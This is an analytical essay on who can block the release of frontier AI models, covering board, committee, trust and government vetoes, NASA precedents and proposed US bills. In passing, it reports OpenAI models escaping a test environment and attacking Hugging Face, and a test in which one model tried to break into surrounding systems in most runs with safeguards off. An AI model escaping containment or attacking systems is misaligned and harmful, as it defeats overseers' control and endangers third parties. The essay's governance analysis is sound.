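If the board still thinks a refusal is mistaken, it can override that one decision openly and leave the approver in the post. The release goes ahead, the record shows who took responsibility for it, and the other approvers don't learn that people lose their jobs for refusing.

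## Which safeguards hold when the chief executive wants to launch

Fixed terms and protected jobs help an approver only if the board is willing to stand up to the chief executive. A chief executive who is convinced a model should launch also has less visible options than firing the approver, and a safeguard that blocks one may not block the others.

### Five ways round an approval gate

A determined executive could:

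1. declare the release out of scope, for example by calling a new model a minor update
2. shorten the review until nobody has time to find a reason to refuse
3. replace or reorganise the reviewers
4. rewrite the policy so that the model passes under new rules
5. override the advice and launch anyway

Any of these can also be ordinary management, as policies on a fast-moving technology sometimes have to change. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework removed persuasion from the dangers it covered and dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

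Changes to a company's rules on scope, staffing or testing are more suspicious when the company makes them while a model is awaiting approval. The company could avoid this suspicion by applying new rules only to models it hasn't started to test, unless the new rules are stricter.

An override is the only one of the five that leaves an obvious trace, because someone launches despite a written objection. An executive who wants to avoid awkward questions would probably try the others first, so a company that tightens only its rules on overrides may end up with more exemptions and shorter reviews.

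The table rates seven safeguards against these moves. A safeguard "stops" a move if the executive can't get past the safeguard alone, "hinders" a move if it makes the move harder, and "exposes" a move if it only lets somebody else find out. Judgements marked (E) are based on a documented case, and those marked (I) are inferred from how the safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Out of scope | Shorter review | New reviewers | New policy | Override |
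|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dissent that needs an answer | Fails (I) | Exposes (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) | Exposes (E) |
| Second approver with a veto | Fails (E) | Hinders (I) | Fails (E) | Fails (I) | Stops (I) |
| Fixed terms, with removal only by the board | Fails (I) | Hinders (I) | Hinders (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) |
| Sealed record and an auditor who reports to the board | Exposes (I) | Exposes (I) | Exposes (I) | Exposes (I) | Exposes (I) |
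| Technical lock that opens only when approvers sign | Hinders (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) | Hinders (I) |
| Board committee that can halt a release | Fails if nobody tells it (E) | Hinders (I) | Hinders (I) | Hinders (I) | Stops (I) |
| Government power to block a release | Hinders (I) | Hinders (I) | Stops (I) | Stops (I) | Stops (E) |

Only five of the 35 judgements rest on a real case. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without submitting it to the joint safety board, so the board had no chance to use its veto. When McDonald refused to sign, Thiokol found someone else who would. OpenAI's directors couldn't have stopped ChatGPT's release, because they learned of it from Twitter. The other two cases, a shuttle launch in 2006 and a government order in 2026, come later in this section. Most of the evidence concerns failures, partly because safeguards that work quietly are seldom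 reported.

Safeguards below the board can at most expose a change of policy. Requiring the board to approve any loosening of the rules would help, but not much if the board usually agrees with the chief executive. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already required board approval for changes. In February 2026, the company still softened its commitment to pause development (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*), presumably with the board's consent.

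### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors.

The board's decision to remove Altman lasted less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The crisis also put at risk a planned share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, from which many employees stood to gain. By 22 November, OpenAI had announced a deal for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

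A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. McCauley testified that some of that distrust concerned what Altman had told directors about safety reviews. But the dismissal was not an attempt to stop a release, so the crisis is poor evidence of what would happen if a board asked for three more weeks of testing. Employees would have much less to lose from a short delay than from the collapse of the company.

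Altman's firing is better evidence about the power to dismiss a chief executive than about the power to delay a launch. A board whose only practical way to resist a launch is dismissal must either do nothing or start a fight it may lose. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation, which made it easy to side with Altman. The power to delay one model and publish the reasons is much easier for a board to use.

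According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the directors' removal of Altman and his return started OpenAI's effort to restructure. The company first proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

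In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight committee that could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. But all four of its members also sat on OpenAI's main board, so Peters questioned how independent it was in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object to its new structure. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the non-profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records several conditions:

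- The committee belongs to the non-profit, and can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information.
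- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes nearly the same terms, which limit several ways an executive could get around the committee. The committee can act below the official thresholds, so an executive can't put a model beyond its reach by calling it low-risk. The notice requirement makes it hard to weaken the committee quietly, and the right to attend meetings makes another surprise launch like ChatGPT's less likely.

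An "effective approval right" could mean that every major release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can block the releases it chooses to examine. The contract should settle this, but the memorandum requires OpenAI to give it to the attorney general, not to publish it. The chief executive's authority under the *Preparedness Framework* suggests that a launch can go ahead if the committee says nothing. If so, the committee has to notice a problem and act before the launch date, which is harder than withholding a signature.

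Critics were divided over how much the conditions achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, welcomed the committee's power to halt releases. But he pointed out that the boards of the non-profit and the company were identical except for Kolter, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The non-profit's power to fire the company's directors means little when the two boards have nearly all the same members. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the non-profit's board.

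Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. It may have delayed several models in private, persuaded executives to add safeguards before a vote was needed, or simply approved everything. Confidentiality can make directors franker, but publishing a yearly count of the releases the committee examined, delayed and approved with conditions would reveal very little about its discussions.

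### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the business than OpenAI's committee. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, while most of the committee's members are also company directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust would gain, over several years, the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

Trustees who object to a release may be unable to stop it in time, because they can normally act only through the directors they elect. Those directors would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive, which might take months, while a launch decision can take an afternoon. The Trust has narrower direct powers over external reviews and some Risk Reports.

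Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees behave foolishly, but it means investors could in principle remove the check if it cost them money.

There is also no publicly known case of the Trust stopping an Anthropic release or otherwise resisting a chief executive who wanted to launch. It would be unfair to conclude much from this, because the Trust's main job is to choose directors, and it may influence releases by choosing cautious ones.

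### Columbia, a 2006 shuttle launch and Starliner

NASA has more experience with independent reviewers facing managers who want to fly. Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of the wing, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

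This stops a programme manager from waiving a requirement or cutting the budget of the people enforcing it, but it does much less to constrain the head of the agency.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to go ahead. The two men wrote their objections on the flight certificate but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

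The safe return is almost no evidence of who was right, since even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the flight would have gone well 99 times out of 100. But as overrides go, this was a good one, because Griffin knew who disagreed and why, he defended his decision in public, and a plan existed for the danger the objectors had in mind. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the launch director didn't know anyone had objected. The reformed system made sure the person in charge heard the dissent, but still let him overrule it.

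The approver can also be the customer, as with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts for NASA. It took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Engineers had known of a helium leak before launch, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Boeing believed the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but in August NASA decided to send it back empty. It landed without trouble, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

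NASA held to its refusal even though the company wanted to finish its test flight. Refusing was easier than in most cases because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. OpenAI similarly could have held its event with an earlier version of GPT-4o that had been tested.

NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, was more critical of the decisions made before and during the flight. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and the report blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its engineering and operational decisions. So an approver outside the company can also want the launch. A government that hopes to stay ahead of China in AI might find it similarly hard to refuse approval for a model.

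### A break-up and a pause at OpenAI

The evidence from OpenAI in summer 2026 is mixed. The Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the leaders for each area of risk all reported to the head of safety.

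Both sides seem to agree that different senior staff at OpenAI are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web makes the fair argument that people can file warnings with a central team and forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more. But those specialists then work inside the teams that want to ship the product. Nobody has shown that OpenAI made the change to get a model approved.

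Days later, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) both report that OpenAI's framework required this at the Critical level. The slowdown is more impressive than a purely voluntary one because OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew which model would trigger it or what the company would have to give up to follow it.

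Besides the two-week pause in some training, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many other jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after it first said Astra might be at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched Astra two days later.

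Some test results supported that judgement. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient while it was preparing to launch. It hasn't said who made the August decision or whether the board's committee took part. The published account gives no minimum refusal rate for release, so it's unclear whether a rate of 75% would have delayed the launch.

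### What a chosen pause can prove

Anthropic took the opposite position that August, saying it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

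Amodei deserves some credit for voluntarily accepting a costly delay. But because he chose it himself, the delay is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's approval gate is binding. A binding gate and one the chief executive can override produce the same result whenever he agrees with the reviewers. Suppose reviewers object to ten releases, and the chief executive agrees with them about seven. The company will hold back those seven under either kind of gate. The gates differ only in the other three cases, which outsiders are least likely to hear about.

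Voluntary pauses show that a leading company can stop a large training run and survive, which weakens the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. They also set a precedent that reviewers can cite the next time. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She takes pacing to mean that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

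Staff may constrain executives more than any committee does. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. That is one outsider's opinion, but it fits what happened in 2023, when employees' threat to resign defeated the board. Chief executives can't easily build the next model without researchers, even if they can ignore an advisory group. But staff don't always use this power to restrain executives. In 2023 they used it to restore one whom the directors no longer trusted, and employees who own shares may not always want to delay a launch.

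### The case for letting the chief executive decide

Giving the chief executive the final say makes it clear whom to blame and allows a quick decision. Speed matters if a new model would help defenders repair security holes before attackers find them. Companies are also competing with increasingly capable Chinese models, which an American veto would not delay.

The argument about excess caution is harder to dismiss. An official who approves a disastrous model will face an inquiry, but one who blocks a useful model will usually hear nothing more, because the people it would have helped don't know who they are. An executive has the opposite incentives, since the company receives much of the benefit of a launch and outsiders may bear most of the harm.

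An invented example shows how far this can distort decisions. A model would bring 100 units of benefit, but with probability p it would cause a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Releasing it is worthwhile if 100 > 1,000p, that is, if p is below 10%.

- An official who gives the benefits only a tenth of their real weight compares 10 with 1,000p, and refuses whenever p is above 1%.
- An executive who gives the harm only a fifth of its real weight compares 100 with 200p, and launches whenever p is below 50%.

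The official wrongly blocks models with a risk between 1% and 10%, and the executive wrongly launches those with a risk between 10% and 50%. Blocking a model with a 5% risk loses 100 − 50 = 50 units, while launching one with a 30% risk loses 300 − 100 = 200. But if models with a 5% risk are more than four times as common as those with a 30% risk, the official's mistakes lose more overall.

An outside veto is therefore easiest to justify for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and hard to justify for routine updates. The example also assumes that everyone knows p, but real decision-makers argue about it, and someone who badly wants to launch will tend to believe the lower estimates.

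### When the government stopped a release

The clearest case of someone overruling an AI company's decision to release a model came from outside the company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

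The order worked, but it was a poor example of how to refuse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's view. Colleagues would rightly object if an approver at a company blocked a launch without written reasons, and a government should meet the same standard.

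Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", but he planned a limited release.

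The Decoder reports that the White House was formally only an adviser, and that an executive order President Trump had signed at the start of June expressly ruled out mandatory approval. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A request from someone who can ban the product may work much like a veto, but there are no published rules on when the government may use it, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

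The administration still prefers agreements to regulation, a preference the vice president praised in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the accord announced that day, six companies accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is non-binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Auditors could expose several of the moves in the table, but a company can ignore what they find.

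### Proposals for a power to block releases

Members of Congress had proposed stronger powers. A House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, calls the attack that prompted the bill "unprecedented". A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

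By 4 December, there were three more developed proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes two proposals from the companies.

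| Proposal | Who would test the model | When the government could block it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | If it seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval, which every covered release would need |
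| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The evaluator could not block it |

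The MONITOR Act comes closest to an approval gate, because a company couldn't launch until somebody outside it had said yes. Under the others, a launch goes ahead unless somebody steps in to stop it. This difference matters most when the reviewer misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could launch if CAISI ran late, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, so the strength of the check would depend on how many staff CAISI had. An executive could then get past the review by submitting a complicated model at a busy time. If the launch had to wait instead, an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models for months, which is a good reason to fund it properly before giving it that power.

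Anthropic's position seems to have narrowed during the year. In June, it proposed a system modelled on aviation in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. The draft bill it was showing lawmakers by October set much stricter conditions for doing so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could also pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. That rule would prevent the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company, as the Nimrod case suggests.

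Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because the evidence before a release is usually about what a model could do, and nobody yet knows who will misuse it or when. But a high threshold would also limit unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

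Supporters of an outside veto mostly argue that companies have a conflict of interest. "No industry gets to police itself", says Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in asking the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. This is a persuasive argument about who should make the final decision, but it doesn't settle whether officials can judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that there are no agreed ways yet to measure several of the most serious risks. Without a good test, an outside approver would be guessing as much as the executive.

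A legal veto would guard against moves that no internal safeguard stops, because a chief executive can't rewrite a statute or reassign the officials who apply it, though a company can lobby for changes to both. The law's scope would remain a weak point, since lawyers would argue about which models it covers.

None of these proposals is law, and any that hasn't passed by early January will have to start again, as will the whistleblower bill if it hasn't passed by then. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A company would release about five major models under its own rules during those 18 months if it kept to the recent pace of about one every 110 days.
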